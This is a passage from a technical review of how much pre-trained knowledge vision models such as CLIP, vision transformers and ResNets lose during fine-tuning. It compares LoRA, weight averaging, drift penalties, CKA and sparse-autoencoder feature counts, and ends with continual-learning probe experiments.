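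Although the LDIFS penalty used only images from the downstream task, CLIP's representations of CIFAR images and traffic signs also moved very little during fine-tuning on satellite images. Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 2.3 points, whereas it fell by 24.6 without the penalty. Fine-tuning on house numbers with LDIFS still lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 11.0 points, compared with 46.2 without it.

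Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion about both penalties. They fine-tuned SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, to match photographs of products sold online, then tested it on matching photographs of food. The weight penalty failed to preserve food matching at any strength that still let the model learn about products. A penalty on the final representation kept food matching close to its original level, but the model learned less about products as the penalty got stronger.

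Ypsilantis and colleagues also calculated the representation penalty on general ImageNet photographs instead of the product images, and found that choosing images similar to the downstream task did harm. That conflicts with Mukhoti and colleagues' finding that the downstream images are enough. Ypsilantis and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks explains the conflict. Matching products the model has never seen may require finer distinctions than sorting images into ten kinds of land, and therefore a larger change to the representations.

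### Learning rate and LoRA

The amount of forgetting also depends on settings that engineers usually choose for other reasons. Xia measured this in the CLIP experiments mentioned earlier, using a vision transformer, a frozen text encoder and small training sets of about 1,500 to 1,900 images. Retention is the percentage of the original zero-shot accuracy that remains after fine-tuning. CLIP started at 61.3% on CIFAR-100, so a retention of 41.2% means an accuracy of about 25%. Random guessing among the 100 classes would give a retention of 1.6%.

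When Xia raised the learning rate from 0.000003 to 0.0001 for full fine-tuning on satellite images, retention on CIFAR-100 fell from 55.0% to 3.7%. The network, task, data and number of passes stayed the same. Retention fell steadily as the learning rate rose in three of the four main combinations of task and method. The exception was LoRA on photographs of pets, which caused almost no forgetting at any setting.

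LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

*A* has *r* rows and *B* has *r* columns, so the correction can change the matrix along at most *r* independent directions. The fixed number α sets the correction's scale. Xia used *r* = 8, so for a 768 by 768 matrix, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Xia applied LoRA to two matrices in each attention step, and also trained the encoder's final projection and the classifier.

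The table compares the two methods, each with the learning rate that gave the best validation accuracy on the downstream task.

| Downstream task | Method | Accuracy on the task | CIFAR-100 retention | Food-101 retention | ImageNet-R retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Full fine-tuning | 97.2% | 41.2% | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| | LoRA | 95.2% | 86.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.3% | 21.8% | 39.7% | 29.4% |
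| | LoRA | 89.9% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Textures | Full fine-tuning | 71.8% | 21.4% | 33.8% | 38.4% |
| | LoRA | 71.2% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 85.5% |
| Traffic signs | Full fine-tuning | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 19.7% |
| | LoRA | 80.8% | 67.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |

LoRA kept far more than full fine-tuning in every case. On pets and textures, its task accuracy was within two points of full fine-tuning's, so it can't have kept more simply because it learned less. On traffic signs, it was nearly 14 points less accurate, so learning less may explain the difference there. The share retained also depends on the test dataset. The same network, fine-tuned on satellite images, kept 84% of its accuracy on food dishes but only 41% on CIFAR-100.

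The loss also depends on which layers change. Updating only the last of the 12 blocks at the highest learning rate changed the encoder's weights more than full fine-tuning did at a lower rate, yet the network retained 83.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning. Changes to earlier layers may do more damage because every later layer depends on them. Training only a classifier on top of the unchanged encoder preserves all of its zero-shot recognition, but reached just 85.1% on the satellite images.

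### Losses from further training on captions

In the cases researchers have measured, CLIP models lose less zero-shot accuracy from further training on captioned images than from fine-tuning on a few classes, which is an especially narrow kind of training. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) reports that training a large CLIP model on long, detailed captions reduced its average zero-shot accuracy by nearly 4%. In *ERCLIP* (2026), one pass through a small dataset of images with long captions reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 3.8 points for a large model and 6.1 for a smaller one. A penalty designed to preserve the old behaviour recovered only 1.5 to 2.1 of those points.

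Captions probably do less damage because they mention many kinds of things, so the model still has to distinguish them during training. The matching objective alone can't explain the difference, because Mukhoti and colleagues used it with class names and saw heavy forgetting. Part of the caption models' drop in zero-shot recognition may also come from the kind of text they were trained on, since a model trained on paragraphs of description could get worse at matching a photograph with a short phrase without losing any visual information.

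### Averaging with the original weights

Engineers can also repair a network after fine-tuning. WiSE-FT, introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), mixes the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks, just as Neyshabur and colleagues mixed two networks fine-tuned from the same start. It works if fine-tuning stays within one low-loss region. On images that differ from the training data, the mixture was 1 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the original CLIP, and on ImageNet itself it matched or beat the fine-tuned network. Results were similar for other models pre-trained on images with text.

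The gains on unrelated tasks can be much larger. After full fine-tuning on satellite images, Xia averaged the fine-tuned weights equally with the original ones. Retention on CIFAR-100 rose from 43.9% to 90.8%, while accuracy on the satellite images was still 94.5%. That is close to LoRA's result and requires no additional training. But the recovery doesn't show that the fine-tuned network still contained the old knowledge on its own, because the original weights, which contain all of that knowledge, make up half of the average.

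### Predicting the loss after one pass

Measuring retention directly requires a labelled test set for every ability of interest. Xia tested whether changes inside the network could predict retention using only a few hundred unlabelled images from the downstream task. After the first of six passes through the training data, CKA between the original and fine-tuned networks, averaged over the 12 blocks, ranked 48 runs by their final CIFAR-100 retention with a correlation of 0.959. CKA at the end of training predicted retention equally well. On textures and traffic signs, the two tasks Xia held out to check the finding, the correlation after one pass was 0.938.

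CKA is predictive this early because the order of the runs hardly changes after the first pass. During that pass, the learning rate is near its peak and the median run completes 40% of its total weight change. If training started more slowly, CKA might be less predictive after the first pass.

Testing the network on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images after one pass was only slightly better, at 0.967. CKA could therefore be an easy-to-compute warning sign, but it predicts the order of the runs better than the amount of loss. For example, full fine-tuning on pets gave a lower CKA than on traffic signs (0.676 versus 0.711) but a higher retention (21.8% versus 7.0%).

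The evidence is also thin, since it comes from a small, single-author study of one model family, four downstream tasks and short training runs. The 48 runs are three repeats of 16 configurations, too few to show that CKA beats simpler measures such as how far the weights or the final representations have moved. In Xia's comparison of satellite-image runs within two points of the best accuracy, choosing by CKA gave 50.1% retention and choosing by movement of the final representation gave 56.9%, while a random choice would have averaged 41.2%. The correlations also don't show that drift causes forgetting, since a high learning rate could produce both.

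### Vision transformers and convolutional networks trained on labels

After fine-tuning a network that was pre-trained on ImageNet's labels, researchers can put its old classification head back and test it on its original task. In *DRIVE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on Food-101, a dataset of 101 dishes, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.0% to 58.4%. They ran similar tests on ResNet-50, which started at 80.1%, and also tried averaging the fine-tuned weights equally with the original ones.

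| Network and task | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, averaged | Downstream task, fine-tuned | Downstream task, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Food-101 | 58.4% | 55.4% | 92.2% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-50, Food-101 | 0.4% | 27.9% | 76.8% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50, Stanford Cars | 0.9% | 10.8% | 90.3% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 2.5% | 55.4% | 86.1% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 30.0% | 63.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% |

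ResNet-50 lost nearly all of its zero-shot recognition after fine-tuning on three of these tasks. After Stanford Dogs, however, it kept 69.3% on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds. The gap between the transformer and the ResNet may be due to how they were trained rather than their designs. The researchers chose the ResNets' learning rates for downstream accuracy alone, from a range that went up to 0.05, and trained them for 20 to 30 passes over the data, so the ResNets' weights may have moved further.

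Averaging was also less reliable here than in Xia's experiments. It restored some of the ResNets' ImageNet accuracy but made them much worse at the new task, and it made the transformer slightly worse at both. The most likely reason is that fine-tuning had moved the weights too far from their starting values for the halfway average to work well, though nobody measured the loss along the path between the starting and fine-tuned weights.

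Liu and colleagues' own remedy gives more weight early in fine-tuning to examples that the pre-trained network already handles well, and later to those that the current network gets wrong. It also gives extra weight to varied examples. After fine-tuning on Food-101 with this method, the transformer kept 76.2% on ImageNet and scored 91.5% on Food-101.

The loss on Food-101 looks avoidable. *Least but not Last* (Quercia, Bangun and colleagues, 2026) fully fine-tuned an ImageNet vision transformer of similar size on the same dataset for up to 200 passes, with a learning rate of 0.00002. The model lost only 5.0 points on ImageNet and reached 89.8% on Food-101. The two losses differ by a factor of five, although the architecture, pre-training data and downstream task were nearly the same.

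Their results for LoRA contradict Xia's. Across 11 image datasets, full fine-tuning lowered ImageNet accuracy by an average of 7.1 points and LoRA lowered it by 8.8. LoRA forgot more on nine of the 11. For textures, it lost 19.7 points, compared with 9.9 for full fine-tuning. Their runs were far longer than Xia's, used a rank of 32 instead of 8, and started from a network pre-trained on labels. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. LoRA limits how many directions a weight matrix can change in, but not how far it can move along them, so a low-rank update can still cause a lot of forgetting with enough training.

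Quercia and colleagues then tested whether it matters which components of a weight matrix are trained. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into components, ordered by how strongly each one amplifies its input. They fine-tuned 32 neighbouring components at a time and froze the rest. On CIFAR-100, training the strongest components lowered ImageNet accuracy by 8.2 points, training the weakest lowered it by 3.4, and training a group about a third of the way down lowered it by 2.6. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 93% each time. Averaged over all 11 datasets, training the group a third of the way down lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, about a third as much as ordinary LoRA, and gave slightly higher accuracy on the new tasks.

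It is surprising that training the middle components worked better than training the weakest, because removing a weak component from the original network does less harm than removing a strong one. The reason may be that training the weakest components also disturbed the strongest one, which was supposed to stay frozen. Comparing the weights before and after training showed that the trained components had rotated towards it. The effect grew with longer training, so a short experiment could easily miss it.

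## Counting surviving features with sparse autoencoders

Two studies compared the features in CLIP's image encoder before and after adapting it to a new task, with very different results. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, found that the strongest features for each class were almost all the same afterwards. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, found only 19% overlap between the features active before and after. The first study left CLIP's weights frozen, so it is weak evidence about full fine-tuning. The second probably overstates the loss, because it analyzed the new network using a dictionary of features made for the old one.

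### A dictionary of features

A network can encode more features than its representation has numbers, because it can store each feature as a direction and let the directions overlap. Each number then takes part in many unrelated features and means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate the features again. Researchers train it on the representations of a finished network, whose own weights stay fixed. For a representation *r*, Morelli and colleagues' version computes

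$$s=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e\,r),\qquad \tilde r=W_d\,s$$

The first matrix gives *r* a score for every entry in a dictionary, which has many more entries than *r* has numbers. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the others to zero. The second matrix holds one direction per entry, and the output is the sum of the kept directions, each multiplied by its score. Training makes this output as close to *r* as possible. Because each image can use only *k* directions, the best dictionary has entries that stand for patterns that recur across images. Training needs no labels. Researchers interpret an entry by looking at the images that score highest on it.

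Morelli and colleagues used 2,048 entries for CLIP's final image representation, which has 512 numbers, and kept 16 active per image. Lim and colleagues used 49,152 entries for an earlier layer with 768 numbers. They penalised the sum of the scores instead of fixing the number of active entries, which left about 149 active at a time.

To count surviving features, a researcher runs the same images through the network before and after fine-tuning, applies the same dictionary to both, and compares the active entries. Suppose the dictionary keeps the two highest-scoring entries per image, and a photograph of a lighthouse scores 5.0 for "tower", 2.1 for "sea" and 2.0 for "stripes". After fine-tuning, the scores are 5.0, 2.0 and 2.1, so "stripes" replaces "sea". Only one of the three entries active in either network is shared, which gives an overlap of 33% even though the representation has hardly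 changed.

A second measure, unexplained variance, shows how well the dictionary still describes the representations. It divides the average squared error of the reconstructed representations by the variance of the original ones. A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the dictionary does no better than always guessing the average representation.

### With frozen weights, almost everything stays

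Lim and colleagues studied MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP without changing its weights. It adds a few trainable vectors, called prompt tokens, to the inputs and first few layers of the text and image encoders. For each of 11 datasets, MaPLe trained the tokens on a few images per class from half of the classes.

The researchers applied one dictionary, trained on the original CLIP, to layer 11 of the 12-layer image encoder. For each class, they ranked the entries by how many image patches activated them. An entry counted as shared if it was roughly in the top 50 both before and after adaptation, lost if it fell from the top 50 to below the top 100, and gained if it did the opposite. The table gives the average counts per class and the accuracy on the classes used for training.

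| Dataset | Shared | Lost | Gained | CLIP's accuracy | MaPLe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Aircraft models | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.7% | 31.2% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

On nine of the 11 datasets, at least 97% of the counted entries were shared. The share was 82% for textures and 60% for satellite images. For satellite images, the entries that became active were specific to particular kinds of land, while entries for aerial views in general were active both before and after adaptation. Lim and colleagues say adaptation may have improved the network's perception of these images, but they leave the question open.

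Accuracy on flowers rose by 32 points while the list of strong features stayed the same, so Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly links existing features to the right classes. They support this by rebuilding layer 11's output from only chosen dictionary entries, then letting the rest of the network finish the classification. With every entry kept, plain CLIP scored 64.8% on ImageNet, close to its usual 68.3%, and with none it scored 0.1%, which is chance. Removing the most common entries for each class lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number at random, so the dictionary had captured information that CLIP uses.

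When the researchers kept the same number of top entries in both models, MaPLe classified more images correctly than CLIP. The results were similar whichever model they used to choose the entries. This suggests that much of the improvement happens after layer 11, in the last block or in the text vectors that act as the head, which MaPLe also changes. The test doesn't fully isolate those changes, since an entry can be active in both models but at different strengths.

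The new links also lowered accuracy on some datasets. On photographs of cars, MaPLe's accuracy on the half of the classes it had not trained on fell from 66.5% to 60.6%, although the entries for those classes barely changed (11.10 shared, 0.12 lost and 0.16 gained). On satellite images, accuracy on the untrained classes fell from 62.4% to 55.8%. So a classifier can get worse at recognising a class while keeping nearly all the features for it, much as in Mai and colleagues' experiments with missing classes. However, accuracy on the untrained classes rose on seven of the 11 datasets.

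Because the weights are frozen, removing the prompt tokens restores the original CLIP exactly. The study therefore can't show how much pre-trained knowledge fine-tuning destroys. Lim and colleagues chose a prompt-based method so that one dictionary would work for both models, and they suggest studying full fine-tuning in future work.

### After full fine-tuning, one in five

Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet for ten passes through the data, updating every weight in the image encoder. They trained the dictionary on the original model's representations and applied it to every version of the network. They also used CKA to compare each version with the original.

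| Network | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% |
| Averaged with the original weights (WiSE-FT) | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on drift | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% |
| SAE-FT, their own method | 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% |

They define overlap as the number of features active in both networks divided by the number active overall, averaged over images. If "overall" means active in either network, as in the lighthouse example, an overlap of 19% means the networks share about five of their 16 features, since the two lists together contain 27 different features. An overlap of 67% means they share about 13 of 16. If they divided by 16 instead, the networks would share about three and 11 features, respectively.

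After ordinary fine-tuning, the dictionary reconstructs the new representations worse than their average would. Morelli and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning changes the basis of the representations, not just how active each feature is, and they describe about 80% of the features as erased.

The penalty on drift resembles LDIFS but applies only to the final representation. It produced a CKA of 1.00 and left the unexplained variance almost unchanged, yet about three features in 16 differed. Morelli and colleagues read this as the model adapting the features it uses. But a fixed cut-off of 16 makes some changes likely even when the representation hardly moves, because small changes in the scores can swap the 16th and 17th entries. We would need to know how much the overlap falls after adding slight noise to the original network's representations, which Morelli and colleagues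 don't report. An overlap of 100% is probably unrealistic for a network that has learned anything.

### SAE-FT: keeping the old dictionary in use

SAE-FT uses the dictionary during fine-tuning to limit what can change. Let Δ*r* be the difference between the new and old representations of an image, and Δ*s* the difference between their scores in the dictionary. The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\lVert \Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k\ \text{inactive before}}|s_k^{\text{new}}|$$

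where *p* is the number of entries. The second term discourages any change that the dictionary can't express. The third penalises entries that the original network did not activate for the same image. Since exactly 16 entries have to be active, discouraging new ones also discourages dropping old ones. The network can still change the strength of the old entries freely.

For one test photograph of a pirate ship, the original CLIP scored an entry for schooners highest, above an entry for pirate ships, and classified the image as a schooner. SAE-FT reversed the order of the two entries and classified the image correctly. On average, it put more weight on entries whose directions were close to the text vector of the correct class.

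This agrees with Lim and colleagues' conclusion that a network can learn a task by using its old features differently, but it isn't independent evidence, because SAE-FT rewards the network for doing that. The 78% overlap shows that CLIP can learn ImageNet while keeping most of its old features. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such reward, so it may not keep as many.

The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet, average accuracy on four sets of unfamiliar images of ImageNet classes, such as sketches, and average accuracy on four other datasets of everyday things, with CLIP's original text vectors as the head.

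| Network | ImageNet | Unfamiliar images | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 86.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 83.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| Penalty on drift | 82.8% | 64.5% | 87.8% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 87.8% |

SAE-FT performed clearly better than full fine-tuning, but almost the same as the simpler penalty on drift. Its largest advantage over that penalty was on wildlife camera photographs, where it scored 38.1 against 34.7 on a 100-point scale when the test images differed from the training data. The score varied by about 1.6 points between training runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gains over a direct penalty marginal, and argue that the main benefit is control over which features change.

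The method adds only about 5% to computing time, but it is sensitive to the dictionary's settings. Halving or doubling the 2,048 entries, or keeping eight or 32 per image instead of 16, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, from 52.6% to between 46.3% and 48.6%. The researchers did not adjust the penalty strengths for each new dictionary, which may explain part of the drop. The paper reports overlap only for the original dictionary, so we don't know whether full fine-tuning would still score 19% with a different one.

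### Why the two counts disagree

Both groups tested the same CLIP model on ImageNet. On that dataset alone, 99% of features survived MaPLe and 19% survived Morelli and colleagues' fine-tuning. Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of training. MaPLe learned a small number of tokens from a few images per class and raised accuracy on the classes it trained on by four points. Morelli and colleagues' fine-tuning could change every weight in the image encoder, used all of ImageNet's training images ten times, and raised accuracy by 13 points.

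The two studies also used different layers. Lim and colleagues stopped at layer 11, before the last block, while Morelli and colleagues used the final representation, which is the head's direct input. Most of the transformer studies discussed above found the largest changes near the output. If fine-tuning mostly changes the last block, a dictionary for layer 11 would have shown more surviving features in Morelli and colleagues' network as well, but nobody has run that comparison.

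The definition used by Morelli and colleagues also tends to give a lower figure than the one used by Lim and colleagues. Morelli and colleagues compare lists image by image, so a swap at the cut-off lowers the score. Lim and colleagues add up activity over all the images in a class, which averages out such swaps, and they ignore any entry that moves only part of the way between their two thresholds. They also look only at the most common entries of each class, so a feature that fires on a few images per class could disappear unnoticed. Their definition would almost certainly give more than 19% for Morelli and colleagues' fine-tuned network, but I doubt it would come near 99%, because the dictionary rebuilds the new representations so badly.

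### The trouble with a fixed dictionary

Suppose a representation encodes "stripes" along its first axis and "sea" along its second, and fine-tuning rotates it by 90 degrees, so that stripes now lie along the second axis. The old dictionary's "sea" feature then activates on a photograph of a zebra. The overlap for that photograph is zero, although a new head could detect stripes as well as before. Like an old classification head, a dictionary trained on the old network is tied to the old coordinates, so a researcher who relies on it will count a rotated feature as erased.

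Morelli and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that the shift in geometry makes it difficult to compare the two models with a fixed dictionary, and give this as a reason to keep the geometry stable. But they don't train a new dictionary on the fine-tuned network or realign the old one, so "erased" is a stronger claim than their measurements support.

The CKA of 0.40 rules out a simple rotation, but it doesn't rule out a stretch like the one in the four-point example at the start, which a new linear head could undo.

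An unexplained variance above 1 doesn't prove erasure either. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every image's representation, the variance would stay the same, but the reconstruction error would grow by whatever part of that vector the dictionary couldn't rebuild. An offset with a squared length slightly greater than the variance could by itself raise the unexplained variance from 0.22 to 1.28 without affecting a linear probe. This is only a possible explanation, but training a new dictionary would test it quickly, since the original took 14 minutes to train once the representations were ready.

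The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with the loss of four-fifths of CLIP's features. With the original text vectors, the fully fine-tuned network scored 83.1% on the four other datasets, compared with 86.7% before fine-tuning. The information needed to classify with those vectors must therefore have survived in nearly the same position. WiSE-FT had a feature overlap of only 43% but scored within 0.2 points of the original. These datasets are easy tests, since ImageNet contains many similar objects. Morelli and colleagues also took the fully fine-tuned network's accuracy from another group's experiments, so the figure may not be for the exact network whose features they counted. Even so, feature overlap seems a poor guide to how much zero-shot ability remains.

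To check their dictionary, Lim and colleagues trained a second one on a MaPLe model adapted to ImageNet and repeated the test of keeping only some entries. The two dictionaries gave consistent results. That is reassuring for ImageNet, but the features hardly changed on that dataset. A dictionary made for the original CLIP is most likely to fail on satellite images, where the 4.1 gained features could partly be old ones in a new position. Lim and colleagues don't report a second dictionary for satellite images.

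### What happens in language models

Low overlap can also occur when the old dictionary still works. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 entries on six language models and applied them to versions fine-tuned for chat. The old dictionaries rebuilt the new representations only 7% to 9% worse. But for the 13% to 17% of tokens whose representations had changed most, only 10% to 50% of the active entries were the same in both models. Since the old entries still described these representations well, they conclude that fine-tuning changed when existing features become active, without adding many new ones.

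Low overlap with good reconstruction suggests that the fine-tuned model uses the old features differently. If overlap is low and reconstruction is bad, as Morelli and colleagues found, the old dictionary no longer fits and the overlap has no clear meaning.

Earlier experiments in *saes usually transfer between base and chat models* found that dictionaries transferred for most chat models but not for Gemma v1 2B. Training an existing dictionary further on 5 million representations from the chat model made it competitive with a new one trained on 800 million. The same extra training on a fine-tuned CLIP might let dictionary entries follow moderate changes in direction while most still represent the same features. It would be less reliable for large changes, because an entry could drift to a different feature.

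### Dictionaries that can follow a moving feature

The obvious alternative, training a separate dictionary on the fine-tuned network and matching the entries, can overstate the loss because dictionaries differ even when the network doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the entries were shared. TopK dictionaries, the type Morelli and colleagues used, were less consistent than those trained with a penalty on the sum of the scores, the type Lim and colleagues used. If a comparison of CLIP before and after fine-tuning found 30% of entries in common, fine-tuning could still have removed no features.

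The disagreement between seeds may matter less than it seems. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the entries that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the representations and preserve the network's predictions. The unstable entries have little effect individually, and together they cover similar small subspaces in each dictionary but divide them up differently. A researcher could therefore get a fair count by training several dictionaries on the original network, keeping only the entries that recur, and looking for those in the fine-tuned network.

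Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, combined the fixed and the separate approach. They trained a small vision transformer from scratch and built a dictionary of 960 entries for each layer at many stages of training. To follow an entry from one network state to another, they computed two scores:

- the correlation between the entry's activity on the old representations and its activity when the same dictionary is applied to the new ones
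- the highest correlation between the entry's old activity and that of any entry in the new state's own dictionary

They kept the higher of the two scores. A rotated feature gets a low first score, but it can still get a high second score if the new dictionary finds it. If the new dictionary happens to miss a feature that survived, the first score can still be high. The method is biased towards finding survivors because the best of 960 correlations will be above zero by chance, so it would need a baseline from unrelated networks.

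Järve and colleagues found that features moved between layers mainly early in training, and more often towards the input than away from it. This is loosely consistent with Merlin and colleagues' claim that invariances move to shallower layers, but Järve and colleagues studied pre-training and left fine-tuning to future work.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) uses another option, a crosscoder, to follow features in a vision transformer. A crosscoder learns one set of scores for several networks, with a separate decoder matrix for each network, so every feature has a direction in the old network and a direction in the new one. If the new direction is as long as the old one but points elsewhere, the feature has rotated, and a new head can usually read it. If the direction has shrunk, the feature has faded and is harder to separate from features that overlap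 with it. If the direction has shrunk to nothing, no later layer can recover the feature. A fixed dictionary would give a low score in all three cases.

Crosscoders are also approximate. Masip and colleagues warn that the features a crosscoder finds depend on modelling choices and may differ between seeds, and they haven't tested how much this affects their results.

A researcher can also keep the dictionary fixed and transform the representations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred dictionaries between language models of different sizes using a linear map plus an offset. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, mapped representations back to their old coordinates before counting features and recovered many that had seemed deleted. Either approach would have directly tested Morelli and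 colleagues' 19% figure.

### Whether the entries are the network's own features

All these counts assume that a dictionary entry corresponds to something the network encodes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained and random dictionaries of the same design for a CLIP model by looking at the images that activate rarely used entries. Some trained entries at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. In a language model, a dictionary whose decoder directions stayed frozen during training explained only 43% of the variance, against 85% for a fully trained one. Yet probes that used just one entry were only slightly less accurate with the frozen dictionary (67%) than with the fully trained one (72%).

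Lim and colleagues found that removing the dictionary entries for a class sharply lowered CLIP's accuracy, which is stronger evidence that the entries matter than their looking meaningful. Morelli and colleagues report no such test for their dictionary. Their overlap figure also weights every active entry equally, so losing an entry that decides the answer counts the same as losing one with almost no effect.

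## Networks trained on one task after another: information lost or only hidden

A network that learns several tasks in turn usually gets much worse at the early ones, but its representations often still contain much of the information needed for them. Training a new probe on the representations, or applying a simple correction to them, recovers a large part of the lost accuracy. The recovery is rarely complete and tends to shrink as the network learns more tasks. Some of the recovered accuracy may not come from surviving knowledge, because a probe can partly recognise even a class that the network was never trained on.

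These experiments come from continual learning, the study of networks that train on a sequence of tasks. Each new task is a fine-tuning run, and the researchers chose the training that came before it. If a network has trained only on five classes of CIFAR-10, its old ability is telling those five classes apart, and the researchers still have the old images, the old head and a copy of the old weights. But most of these networks are small and had much less knowledge to lose than a large pre-trained backbone.

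### Old heads and new probes

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* compares two tests of forgetting on several task sequences. Each task had its own head, and the researchers specified which head to use. After training on the later tasks, they measured accuracy on the first task with its original head, then with a new linear probe trained on the first task's images.

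| First task | Later tasks | Network | Accuracy before | Old head after | New probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five CIFAR-10 classes | The other five | ResNet | 85% | 63.6% | 80.1% |
| Ten CIFAR-100 classes | Nine more sets of ten | ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet | 67 indoor scenes | VGG-16 | 71.6% | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 200 bird species | VGG-16 | 71.6% | 50.9% | 64.5% |

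The ImageNet rows cover ordinary fine-tuning of a pre-trained network. In both rows, the probe recovered roughly two-thirds of the points that the old head had lost. On CIFAR-10, probes on the two earliest blocks of the ResNet improved by about a point. An earlier study with the same training procedure found a CKA of only 0.22 in the last block, which suggests near-total change, but the probe on that block lost less than 6 points.

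The choice of test also affects which remedies look good. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the old head's outputs while the network trains on new images. After fine-tuning on birds, the old head scored 63.6% with LwF, compared with 50.9% without it. New probes scored 67.2% with LwF, compared with 64.5% without it. LwF therefore helped mostly by keeping the head and backbone matched, and only a little by preserving information that would otherwise have been lost. Making the ResNet-18 four times as wide had the opposite effect. The old head's accuracy after ten tasks hardly changed, from 20.8% to 21.2%, but the probe's rose from 64.8% to 70.5%.

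Training a probe requires the old training data, which an engineer may no longer have. The researchers also tried a repair that needs less of this data, on a network trained to place images of the same class close together. They kept five images per old class and used nearest-class-mean classification, as Mai and colleagues did. After ten tasks, this gave 48.0% accuracy on the first task, well below a full probe but more than twice the accuracy of an ordinary network's old head.

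### What a probe finds in a network that never saw the class

Later tasks can teach a network features that help with earlier ones, so a probe's accuracy on an earlier task can overstate how much the network retained. One result in the same study suggests that this happens. When the ResNet-18 saw each training image only once, it classified 18.6% of the first task's images correctly just after learning that task. After nine more tasks, a probe classified 39.8% correctly. The probe had more training than the original head, which explains some of the rise, but features learned on the later tasks probably contributed too.

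Yong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without its aeroplane images, and its head never predicted "aeroplane". They then froze the backbone and fitted a probe to all ten classes. The probe recognised 45.1% of the aeroplanes, compared with 98.2% for a network that had trained on them. Random guessing would give 10%.

The share of a network's knowledge that survives should therefore be

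$$\text{share surviving}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{never}}}$$

where *A* is probe accuracy and "never" refers to a network that did not train on the old task. One method for removing a class, SSD, weakens the weights that matter most for it. It cut the head's accuracy on aeroplanes to 0%, but a probe still recognised 70.2% of them. If the baseline is guessing, 68% of the network's knowledge of aeroplanes survived. With the never-trained network as the baseline, the figure is 47%.

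The 45% won't apply everywhere. The backbone started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which contains many vehicles but no aeroplanes, and CIFAR-10's other classes include ships and lorries. A class with no similar classes in either dataset would probably score lower.

The continual-learning results in the table above lack this baseline, which would require training a network on only the nine later CIFAR-100 tasks and probing it for the first. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 64.8% the network kept from the first task and how much it learned from the later ones. This matters less for the ImageNet results, because a network can't learn much about ImageNet's 1,000 classes from about 6,000 photographs of birds.

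Yong and colleagues also looked for traces of old training by measuring how quickly networks relearned, using the same control. They fine-tuned each network on five aeroplane images until it recognised 90% of the aeroplanes in the test set. Seven of the ten networks that had never been trained on aeroplanes reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes, and by then their accuracy on the other classes had dropped to between 36% and 58%. The networks treated with SSD needed only 25 to 35 passes and kept about 80% accuracy on the other classes, so some trace of the original training must have remained in them.

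### Mapping new representations back to old ones

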